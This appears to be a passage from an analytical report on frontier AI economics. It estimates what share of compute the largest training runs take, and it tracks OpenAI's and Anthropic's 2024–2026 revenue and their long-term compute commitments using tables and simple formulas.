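Denain and Wu measured the share of spending that goes to final training runs. The share of FLOP is probably larger, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging, while developers keep chips as busy as they can during a final run. For example, if final runs took 10% of spending at 40% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would perform about 18% of the FLOP. Estimates of a run's size from a budget should therefore use the run's own utilisation, because the average across all R&D would make the run look too small.

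### From several runs to the largest

These percentages cover every model a company released in a year, so the largest run took a smaller share. Denain and Wu put Hailuo 02 at about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, but their median cost for it, $18 million, would be 56% of the $32 million total. On these figures, the largest run took 9–13% of MiniMax's R&D compute. OpenAI's $0.5 billion covers GPT-4.5 and several other models. If GPT-4.5 accounted for 40–90% of that, the largest run took about 4–9% of OpenAI's R&D compute.

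Under this method, a run that never led to a release counts as an experiment, however large it was. The most expensive run of any kind could therefore have a higher share of the compute budget than the most expensive one that led to a release. Some experiments are large by past standards. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of GPT-4-scale models at the same time, and that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

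The number of chips gives an upper limit on the share. If a developer's R&D computing grows by a factor of g over a year, a run that fills all of it for the last L years of that year uses this fraction of the year's total:

(1 − g^(−L)) ÷ (1 − g^(−1))

If R&D compute triples over a year, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's power capacity has grown, a three-month run on every R&D chip uses 36% of the year's R&D compute, and a six-month run uses 63%. By the same calculation, a three-month run that uses 8% of the year's R&D compute occupies 22% of the R&D chips during those months, so even an ordinary flagship run leaves noticeably fewer chips for everyone else in the company.

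In practice, a developer could hardly use every R&D chip for one run, because a single run is much easier on one kind of chip in one place. Forlini reports that Anthropic, for example, spreads its work over four families of chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

### What could raise or lower the shares

Reinforcement learning can both raise and lower the largest training run's share of R&D compute. It raises the share by adding a stage to the final run that has a high cost per FLOP. It lowers the share when a developer applies new rounds of it to an old base model and releases the result, because the year's training is then spread over more releases. Experiments with reinforcement learning are also expensive, and they add to the spending outside the run. Post-training probably accounts for a good deal more of a run's cost than it used to, but it is unclear whether the run's share of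 R&D compute has risen too.

AI agents that run experiments probably lower the share of compute that goes into one training run for now. When researchers' time limits the number of experiments, agents make more experiments possible and so raise demand for experimental compute. They could eventually have the opposite effect if they choose experiments so well that a developer needs fewer. AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That 12% is more than OpenAI's estimated share for all of its final runs in 2024. Anthropic published the estimates to promote compute allocation as a public measure of the pace of AI development. It writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside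 frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down.

Companies behind the frontier could in theory skip many experiments by copying what already works, whether by reading papers, hiring researchers, or training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). MiniMax's high share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Denain and Wu mention weak evidence that Z.ai may also have distilled from frontier models, since its GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and so is MiniMax's once the Hailuo models are left out. With three companies and such wide intervals, the data aren't enough to tell whether copying raises the share.

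Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reasons to doubt that copying helps followers much. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. Leaders also copy from smaller developers, especially when those release their models openly, and researchers move between companies in both directions. If copying did help much, a bound calculated from a leader's shares would be too strict for a follower. A developer that puts 23% of its R&D compute into final runs, like MiniMax, needs less than half as much R&D compute for the same runs as one that puts in 10%, like OpenAI.

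Committing to one very large run would change the share most, and could do so within months. A company that believed it had found a reliable method, or feared that a rival was about to overtake it, could stop most of its experiments and use their chips for a single run. The risk is considerable because developers need experiments to learn whether a method still works at a larger scale, and a failed run would have displaced a large part of the year's research. Delaying experiments would also delay the next model.

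### How wide the conversion is

The table combines these shares into four cases. The lowest case uses OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference in 2025 and assumes the largest run takes 40% of what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. The middle case uses Anthropic's 2025 split and assumes the largest run takes most of a 10% total for final runs. The high case assumes a share for final runs like MiniMax's, with nearly all of it going to one model. In the last case, a developer devotes every R&D chip to one run for the final three months of the year.

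| Case | R&D share | Largest run's share of R&D compute | Share of the whole compute budget | Cost of the run per $10 billion of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many runs of similar size | 50% | 4% | 2% | $0.2 billion |
| Middle case | 60% | 8% | 5% | $0.5 billion |
| Heavy emphasis on one model | 70% | 20% | 14% | $1.4 billion |
| All R&D chips for three months | 70% | 36% | 25% | $2.5 billion |

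For the same compute budget, the cost of the largest run varies by a factor of seven across the first three cases, and by more than twelve if the last is included. Most frontier developers probably spend between 2% and 10% of their compute budget on their largest run in a normal year. This is a judgement from thin evidence, because the only estimate of the share of R&D compute used by a frontier developer's final runs is for OpenAI in 2024. In the middle case, OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would pay for a largest run of about $2.4 billion. That is within the $1.7–2.9 billion that the cost trends suggest for December 2026, but the agreement is not very surprising with a range this wide.

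The conversion is just as loose in reverse. A developer with a yearly compute budget of $4 billion can do a $1 billion run if it puts every R&D chip into it for three months, while a developer that spreads its effort over many models might not attempt the same run on less than $50 billion. A limit on a company's yearly compute spending therefore rules out very few runs that cost less than a quarter of that limit. A run can also cost more than a quarter if it lasts longer than three months, takes chips from inference or falls across two budget years. Taking chips from inference is the least attractive of these options for a company that depends on sales, because it cuts the revenue that pays for the chips.

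Developers also choose these shares and could change them if money became tight. If compute budgets stopped growing, a developer in the middle case could still make its largest run about five times as expensive by moving to the last case. At the recent growth rate of 3× to 3.5× a year, that would continue the trend in training costs for another 16 to 18 months. The developer could do this only once, and giving up experiments would probably make later runs less worthwhile.

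## How fast AI revenue is growing and how long it could continue

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue is now about $130 billion, roughly sixty times what it was at the start of 2024. Investors and lenders also consider this revenue when deciding how much to put in, so a lasting slowdown in its growth would limit outside funding too.

### From $2 billion to $130 billion

You and Bye put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion by August. Revenue roughly tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. Between January and August 2026 it grew at an annualised rate of 7.5×. The table adds figures for each company and for one later date, mostly from Sacra.

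| Annualised revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5–6 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $80 billion | $130 billion |

Quarterly revenue, which counts only sales already made, has also grown fast. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to US$10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

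| Actual revenue in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $10.4 billion | |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion | 75% |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $27.0 billion | 48% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been 52%. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.6× a year. The second-quarter pace would have compounded to about 35×, which no company of that size could keep up for long.

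OpenAI's revenue growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said enterprise sales had doubled and consumer sales had risen 20%, and that each now brings in half of revenue, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Enterprise revenue must therefore have risen from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, accounting for three quarters of the company's growth.

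The few figures available for the fourth quarter suggest that growth slowed. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, a gain of 23% in about three months. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that in October the company had expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

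Combined annualised revenue grew about 24% between August and the end of October. At that pace it would double in about ten months, compared with five and a half months in 2025 and a little over seven in 2024. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and their dates imprecise. The slowdown could also be temporary, since OpenAI grew 18% in one quarter and 50% in the next. Quarterly accounts will be slow to reflect any pause. Even if OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at $50 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third.

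### What counts as revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic annualise revenue by multiplying four weeks of it by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. By this measure, OpenAI ended 2025 with revenue of $20 billion a year, but its actual revenue for the year was $13.1 billion, according to a figure from The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI*. The types of revenue included also vary. Willison noted that the $10 billion of annual recurring revenue OpenAI announced in 2025 excluded large one-time deals and licensing income from Microsoft.

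The word "recurring" also overstates how stable this revenue is. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for tokens as they use them, with a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch. The pay-as-you-go customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so a run rate based on four busy weeks doesn't guarantee a year of sales at that pace.

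The largest difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures comes from how they count sales through cloud companies. When a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share, which would be $20 according to Albergotti (2026), *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*. Accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

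OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an internal memo that Anthropic's arrangements with Amazon and Google artificially boost its headline revenue, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. The effect seems real but fairly small. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who thinks OpenAI's accounting method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. Albergotti reported in April that Anthropic's method would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue, then around $25 billion.

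With these adjustments, the August total of $105 billion becomes about $100 billion if both companies count only their own share, and about $113 billion if both count the full price. The choice of method matters a good deal when comparing the two companies, but much less when measuring their combined growth, as long as neither changes its method.

The lower figure is the better guide to training budgets because the cloud company's cut can't be spent on research. OpenAI also has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, and its reported revenue includes that money. If the agreement still covers all of OpenAI's sales, Microsoft's share is about $10 billion a year at the current rate.

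Companies also choose what to disclose. Before its prospectus, Anthropic had published run rates but no quarterly revenue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. OpenAI, which has put off its listing until 2027, shared its third-quarter results on a call with investors while raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

Albergotti warns that leaked figures hardly ever match what companies report once they go public, though Anthropic's did. In August, Fortune (2026) described documents that put Anthropic's revenue at $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second, and both figures agree with the later prospectus. A leak about OpenAI was much less accurate. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, but nine days later *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills,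 2026) put it at $50 billion. A single report of OpenAI's revenue could therefore be wrong by more than a quarter.

### The rest of the market, and China

Adding up revenue across the industry can count some of it twice. A company that sells a coding tool built on Claude counts everything its customers pay as revenue, and Anthropic also counts what that company spends on Claude. Among start-ups, this overlap is probably small. The Decoder cites an analysis of 34 AI start-ups that together earned close to $80 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89% of that, and the other 32 earned only about $9 billion combined.

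The research group Exponential View removes such overlaps from its estimate of all generative AI revenue. You and Bye give that estimate as about $175 billion a year in June 2026 and close to $200 billion by August. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore earn about half of the total. Every other company that mainly develops models earned less than $1 billion a year when You and Bye last had figures, so most of the other half presumably goes to large technology companies and application makers.

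China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Based on the August total, that would be about $10 billion a year, or less than $2 billion per firm on average. Their income comes from consumer apps, access to models, work for businesses and governments, licence fees, and extra sales of cloud services and advertising. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* contrasts this with the subscriptions and direct payments for model access that foreign rivals rely on. Chinese firms often offer free or very cheap access to win customers.

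Revenue on this scale would not normally pay for a frontier training run. If a firm spent $2 billion a year on computing and put 5% of it into its largest run, as in the middle case of the previous section, the run would cost $100 million, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A firm with a rich parent company could spend more.

Chinese developers may affect training budgets by limiting the prices their American rivals can charge. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers are turning to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which has pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to release cheaper models.

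### Stacked S-curves

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve. They start slowly, climb steeply, and flatten once most of the people who want the product have it. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may be a stack of such curves, each set off by a new capability.

ChatGPT set off the first period of rapid revenue growth at OpenAI. The company's revenue was $28 million in 2022, and its annualised revenue reached $1 billion during 2023. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that two growth rates fitted the company's figures from March 2023 to August 2025 better than one did, with revenue growing 13.8× a year until the end of 2023 and 3.2× a year after that.

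Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, seem to have started the second curve. You and Bye date the turning point to around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of that year. It passed $30 billion in April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*, and $47 billion in May. If the S-curve reading is right, the slowdown since the summer is the start of the curve's flat part, and growth will keep slowing until some new capability starts another curve. You and Bye suggest this capability could be agents that can take on large projects or agents that automate office work outside programming.

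Limited computing capacity is another reason to expect slower growth. Anthropic kept growing despite this limit in early 2026 by roughly tripling its revenue per dollar spent on inference, but it is unlikely to repeat that every year while rivals are cutting prices. Customers' budgets could also slow growth. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies pushing back against their AI bills in June, although Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in the following quarter.

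### Growth that follows the work

The case for continued growth is that AI could earn money from far more than software budgets. If it can do a large share of people's work, developers can charge for part of the value of that work. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gave a very rough estimate of the potential revenue from OpenAI's current and near-term products:

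world output × share of work that AI can help with × productivity gain × share of the gain that the developer captures

= $110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion a year

Work that people can do remotely produces 20% of world output. If the productivity gain from AI on this work stays at 10% and developers capture a tenth of it, their potential revenue is about $220 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together already earn about 60% of that, which leaves less than one doubling. If better models raise the gain to 50%, potential revenue is $1.1 trillion, though competition could reduce the share that developers keep. The two readings therefore differ mainly on how much more useful the models will become.

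You and Bye think how long revenue keeps growing depends on progress in AI and on diffusion, the spread of existing technology to new users. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, but progress could keep creating new things to sell. Even without progress, they expect revenue to grow for some time. If the two companies earn more than $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stop improving, You and Bye think AI will still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

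Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, sooner than an apparent slowdown in its growth had suggested. Epoch AI's earlier comparison of the two companies had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth slowed from about 10× a year to 7× after July 2025. At the slower rate, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI around December 2026.

The autumn 2026 figures fit the S-curve reading somewhat better, but they cover only about three months. OpenAI's enterprise sales also doubled in the summer, which suggests that agents are still spreading to new customers. Revenue seems more likely to grow two- to threefold over the next year than to stop growing or return to its early 2026 pace of growth.

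### Six years to the size of the world economy

The two companies' revenue is about one-thousandth of world output. Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold every two years, and so about a thousandfold in six. You and Bye point out that six more years of tripling would therefore make the companies' revenue as large as today's world economy. The time needed is ln(W/R) ÷ ln(g), where W is world output, R is current revenue and g is the yearly growth factor. Starting from $105 billion, revenue would reach today's world output of $110 trillion in 6.3 years at 3× a year, 10 years at 2×, and 4.6 years at the 2025 rate of 4.6×.

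You and Bye use this calculation to argue that either growth slows within about six years or AI transforms the economy. They do not offer it as a forecast, and it does not show when a slowdown would start. Growth could stall next year, or after revenue has risen another hundredfold. Revenue is also not directly comparable with world output, which counts only the value each business adds, not what it buys from others. And an AI industry of that size would probably make the world economy much larger.

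If the companies' revenue tripled twice more, it would reach almost $1 trillion a year, which is still less than 1% of world output. World output is therefore far too large to limit the cost of the next few training runs.

### A soft cap near $100 billion

A much lower limit comes from a 2025 comment on *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post about whether revenue would catch up before investors' money ran out. The commenter argued that any one company's revenue had a soft cap of about $100 billion a year unless models became significantly more capable. A company could reach that level by making money from people who use a chatbot for free, or by selling assistants to highly paid professionals. For example, two billion users bringing in $5 a month each would produce $120 billion a year.

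Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has passed the $100 billion cap, on the figures available so far. Anthropic was closest, at about $80 billion at the end of October. If it keeps growing 23% a quarter, it will reach $100 billion around the beginning of February 2027. OpenAI is at half the cap. Its consumer business brings in only about $20 billion a year from 1.2 billion weekly users, or $1.40 per user per month, so it would have to earn several times as much from each user to reach $100 billion through that business.

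The cap is hard to test because it applies only if capabilities stay about the same. Models have improved a lot since the comment, especially at programming, so a company passing $100 billion in 2027 would not disprove it. The commenter also thought OpenAI was better placed than anyone but Google to build the largest training systems, and that view looks weaker now. It relied on OpenAI's casual users being more loyal than businesses that connect their own software to a model and can easily switch, but those businesses supplied most of the revenue growth in 2026.

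Even if a developer's revenue were capped at $100 billion a year, its training runs could still get larger. If it spent 58% of its revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, it would have a compute budget of $58 billion. Its largest run would cost about $3 billion in the middle case of the previous section. If the budget stayed flat and 70% of it went to R&D, a run on every R&D chip for three months would cost about $10 billion. On the cost trends described earlier, the largest run would pass $3 billion by late 2027 and $10 billion between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Money from investors and lenders could raise these spending limits, so that costs would reach them later.

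## How developers commit to compute on the strength of expected revenue

Developers have to decide how much compute to buy long before they know what they will earn with it. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). How much it can spend on training in late 2027 therefore depends largely on the revenue it expected when it signed contracts in 2026.

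### The commitment rule

A developer that means to pay for computing out of its sales can work out how much to order with a simple rule:

compute affordable at delivery = present revenue × expected growth × share of revenue that can go to compute

Expected growth is the factor by which revenue is expected to rise between ordering compute and receiving it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualises to $68 billion, and 58% of it went to compute. At that share, the company can afford about $118 billion of compute a year if revenue triples by the time new capacity arrives, but only $59 billion if revenue grows 1.5×.

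Suppose Anthropic orders $118 billion of compute expecting its revenue to grow 3×, but revenue grows only 1.5×, to $102 billion a year. It then owes more for compute than it takes in. Compute's share of revenue is the planned share × expected growth ÷ actual growth, here 58% × 3 ÷ 1.5, or 116%.

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in one quarter, and that share could go higher. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and a charitable matching programme, was 15% in the third quarter. Everything other than compute therefore took about 27% of revenue, so Anthropic could have spent up to 73% on compute without making a loss on this measure. With $118 billion of compute on order, it would need revenue growth of about 2.4× to break even. At 1.5×, it would lose roughly $44 billion in the first year. That is a third of the $131.7 billion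 in cash and short-term investments that Parekh reports it held at the end of June, so Anthropic could probably survive one mistake of that size.

Longer lead times make forecasting mistakes larger because errors in the growth rate compound. Over 18 months, revenue grows 5.2× at a yearly rate of 3×, but only 1.8× at a yearly rate of 1.5×. A developer that planned for 3× yearly growth and got 1.5× would owe 164% of its revenue for compute.

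Ordering too little compute is also expensive. A developer that plans for revenue to grow 1.5× and sees it grow 3× has half the capacity it could have paid for, and must buy more at short notice or turn customers away. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2026.

### Anthropic's compute bill by quarter

The table uses press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus and its November amendment. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from reported growth rates and ratios, and the compute figure for the last quarter of 2025 relies on Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year.

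| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.60 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.70 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.1 billion | about $2.4 billion | about $0.90 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
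| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 |

Throughout 2025, Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned, and investors paid the difference, so its revenue did not cap its spending that year. Its compute spending also grew much more smoothly than its revenue. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, compute spending rose about tenfold and revenue about 45-fold, with most of the revenue growth coming in 2026. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic ordered most of its compute in advance and its sales then came in above or below plan.

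In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had clearly ordered too little compute, and it bought about half of its compute on expensive short-term contracts. The other half cost $4.9 billion, a large commitment at 3.5 times the company's entire revenue in the same quarter of 2025. The order fell short because revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

A developer can get compute in less than the usual 12 to 18 months if another company has spare capacity. Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, made in May 2026, was for chips in a data centre that SpaceX had already built. However, a developer has no guarantee that spare capacity will be available when it needs it.

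The short-term contracts probably explain much of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute from 2.1 to 1.7. Anthropic has not disclosed the premium it pays for short-term capacity. If the premium were about 50%, and the company had bought very little such capacity in the second quarter, the premium alone would account for the rise in compute from 48% to 58% of revenue. Dina reports that TechCrunch thought the dip in margins was more likely temporary than lasting. That seems reasonable, provided the cheaper long-term capacity arrives on time and customers still want it.

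### $895 billion of future payments

Anthropic's amended filing lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $161 billion is for five-year leases of Google's TPUs through Broadcom, and about $115 billion is for Google's cloud service, according to Parekh. Forlini reports that the deals with SpaceX run through 2029 and are worth up to $120.5 billion. Agreements with Amazon and Oracle are worth more than $100 billion each, according to Deutscher.

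Earlier reports gave lower totals, mainly because they counted different things or predated the latest deals. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the first version of the filing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The $895.4 billion covers leases that have not started and some agreements that Anthropic signed after September.

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments belongs to agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic could therefore avoid up to a quarter of the payments, depending on the terms. The total also leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that do not fix a dollar amount. Some of the long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that Anthropic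 can owe the money even if it leaves the chips idle.

The payments are also spread over almost twenty years. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027, compared with compute spending at an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Whether $69.8 billion is a lot depends on how fast revenue grows that year.

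| Revenue from October 2026 | Revenue in the year to September 2027 | Share needed for the $69.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $68 billion | 103% |
| Stays at October's annualised $80 billion | $80 billion | 87% |
| Grows 23% a quarter, as between July and October | $117 billion | 60% |
| Grows 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter | $195 billion | 36% |

The figure in the third row is very close to the 58% that Anthropic spends on compute now. Anthropic therefore seems to be planning its commitments for the coming year around revenue slightly more than doubling, which would be slower growth than in any recent year. It would have to pay for some of its compute out of savings if revenue stopped growing, and would be short of capacity again if growth returned to 47% a quarter.

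After September 2027, Anthropic's commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If the company spent 58% of its revenue on them, it would need $200 billion a year in sales to pay for them, or about $159 billion at the break-even share of 73%. These figures are consistent with Williams's estimate that Anthropic needs revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Reaching that level by 2029 would require revenue to grow by roughly 1.5× a year, which is far below the company's past growth but still very fast for a business of its size.

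Anthropic has signed more of these contracts as its sales have grown. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments, which are only part of the total, rose from $55 billion at the start of 2026 to about $314 billion in the third quarter. Commitments therefore grew nearly sixfold while annualised revenue grew almost ninefold. Current revenue affects spending largely by serving as evidence of future revenue.

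### OpenAI spends further ahead of its sales

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and brought in $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. An estimated $16–17 billion of that spending went to compute, roughly 1.25 times its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives this estimate some support, finding that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest compute supplier and also one of its investors. OpenAI's net loss was about $38.5 billion, according to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The loss was larger than the gap between spending and revenue, and much of the difference came from revaluing investors' stakes.

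OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its revenue was $22.4 billion in the first three quarters, and will be about $35 billion for the year if annualised revenue stays at $50 billion. Compute would then cost about 1.4 times revenue. Anthropic's compute cost 0.57 times its revenue over the first nine months of 2026. Part of the difference is that OpenAI serves more than a billion people a week, most of whom pay nothing, so much of its inference earns no direct revenue. OpenAI also excludes cloud companies' share of sales from its revenue, while Anthropic includes it.

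OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above an earlier forecast. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in one recent quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million.

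OpenAI's plans also show how closely spending follows expectations. In February 2026, the company gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put the target at $856 billion, yet projected cash burn fell to $278 billion. If both targets cover the same years, OpenAI must have expected over $250 billion more from customers, or large savings elsewhere. By September, its compute contracts came to about $750 billion by Parekh's count, which is 15 times its annualised revenue in November. Anthropic's $895 billion is about 11 times its annualised revenue at the end of October.

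In the months since then, OpenAI has made a mild version of the mistake in the worked example. In October, it expected annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, but in late November the figure was still about $50 billion. Until sales catch up, any compute it ordered based on the higher figure will take up a share of revenue 40% larger than planned.

### Whether revenue drives compute or compute drives revenue

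Since early 2025, revenue and compute spending have risen together at both companies. Revenue may be setting the pace, since customers' payments cover a growing part of the spending. But the two would rise together even if chips, not money, were the limit, because a developer with more customers than capacity can increase its revenue only as fast as new data centres open. Better models could also drive both, since they attract customers and make further training look more worthwhile.

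There is decent evidence that a shortage of compute limited Anthropic's revenue in 2026. The company paid a large premium for short-term capacity, which makes little sense unless it expected to earn even more from that capacity or badly needed it for research. Parekh quotes The Information as writing that every server Anthropic plugs in sooner to run its products "could be wildly profitable". Parekh's own chart puts the gain from starting early at $1.3 billion a month.

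The same chart puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 5 for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and more than 15 by 2028. If these are year-end figures, annualised revenue per gigawatt rose from about $6 billion at the end of 2025 to at least $16 billion in October 2026. If it now stays at $16 billion, capacity would limit Anthropic's annualised revenue to about $150 billion at the end of 2027 and $240 billion at the end of 2028, and revenue growth would slow in 2027 regardless of demand. To grow faster, Anthropic would have to open data centres sooner, charge more or serve more customers with the same chips.

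Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI accelerated during their recent revenue slowdowns, so current sales were not setting the limit on it. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, while the growth of its compute spending rose from about 67% to 77%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat from late September to late November, while its spending accelerated. This is a rough test and weak evidence about the longer run, because both companies were partly paying for contracts they had signed when they expected faster growth. If lower revenue reduces spending, the effect should appear mostly in the contracts they sign next and in the capacity that arrives in 2028.

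The shortage of compute may also be easing. The Information ran a headline around the start of December about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, extra chips will bring in less revenue than they did in the summer, and developers' sales will depend more on customer demand.

In the short run, disappointing revenue could make a large training run easier. A developer with take-or-pay contracts must pay for its chips even if it has fewer customers than it planned for. Using the spare chips for training costs little beyond the sales they might have earned, so the developer's largest training run could grow in the same year that its finances get worse.

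### Current revenue as a lower bound

On one view, a developer's current revenue is only a lower bound on what it can spend on compute. The best evidence for this is Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's data centre programme, which was worth more than five times the company's annualised revenue when it was announced. Lenders agreed to much of the debt before revenue rose sharply, relying on payments that Anthropic had promised to make from future sales, though they are paying out the largest part in stages as the chips arrive. On this view, a forecast that limits compute to some fraction of this year's revenue will be far too low whenever investors expect growth.

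The lower bound is less than total revenue, because a developer has to pay its staff and other costs first. For Anthropic, the lower bound would be about 73% of revenue, or $50 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

Someone still has to pay for the compute eventually. Lenders want their money back with interest, shareholders want a return, and Anthropic's suppliers have contracts lasting many years. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments, as Kahn reports, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the amended prospectus about the company's "substantial and growing financial obligations".

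Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than it has. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 1.2% of its own commitments. Kahn says it is trying to move businesses to multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. These contracts would make its revenue safer, but the discounts would reduce what it earns from the same chips.

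The two views are compatible, because they concern different periods. Over the life of its contracts, a developer has to satisfy

present value of compute payments ≤ cash on hand + present value of (revenue − other costs) + new outside money

where present value means that later payments count for less. New outside money can cover a gap for years, but investors will supply it only if they expect later revenue to give them a return. Revenue therefore limits the total that a developer can spend over many years, while the amount it can spend in any one year depends much more on cash and confidence.

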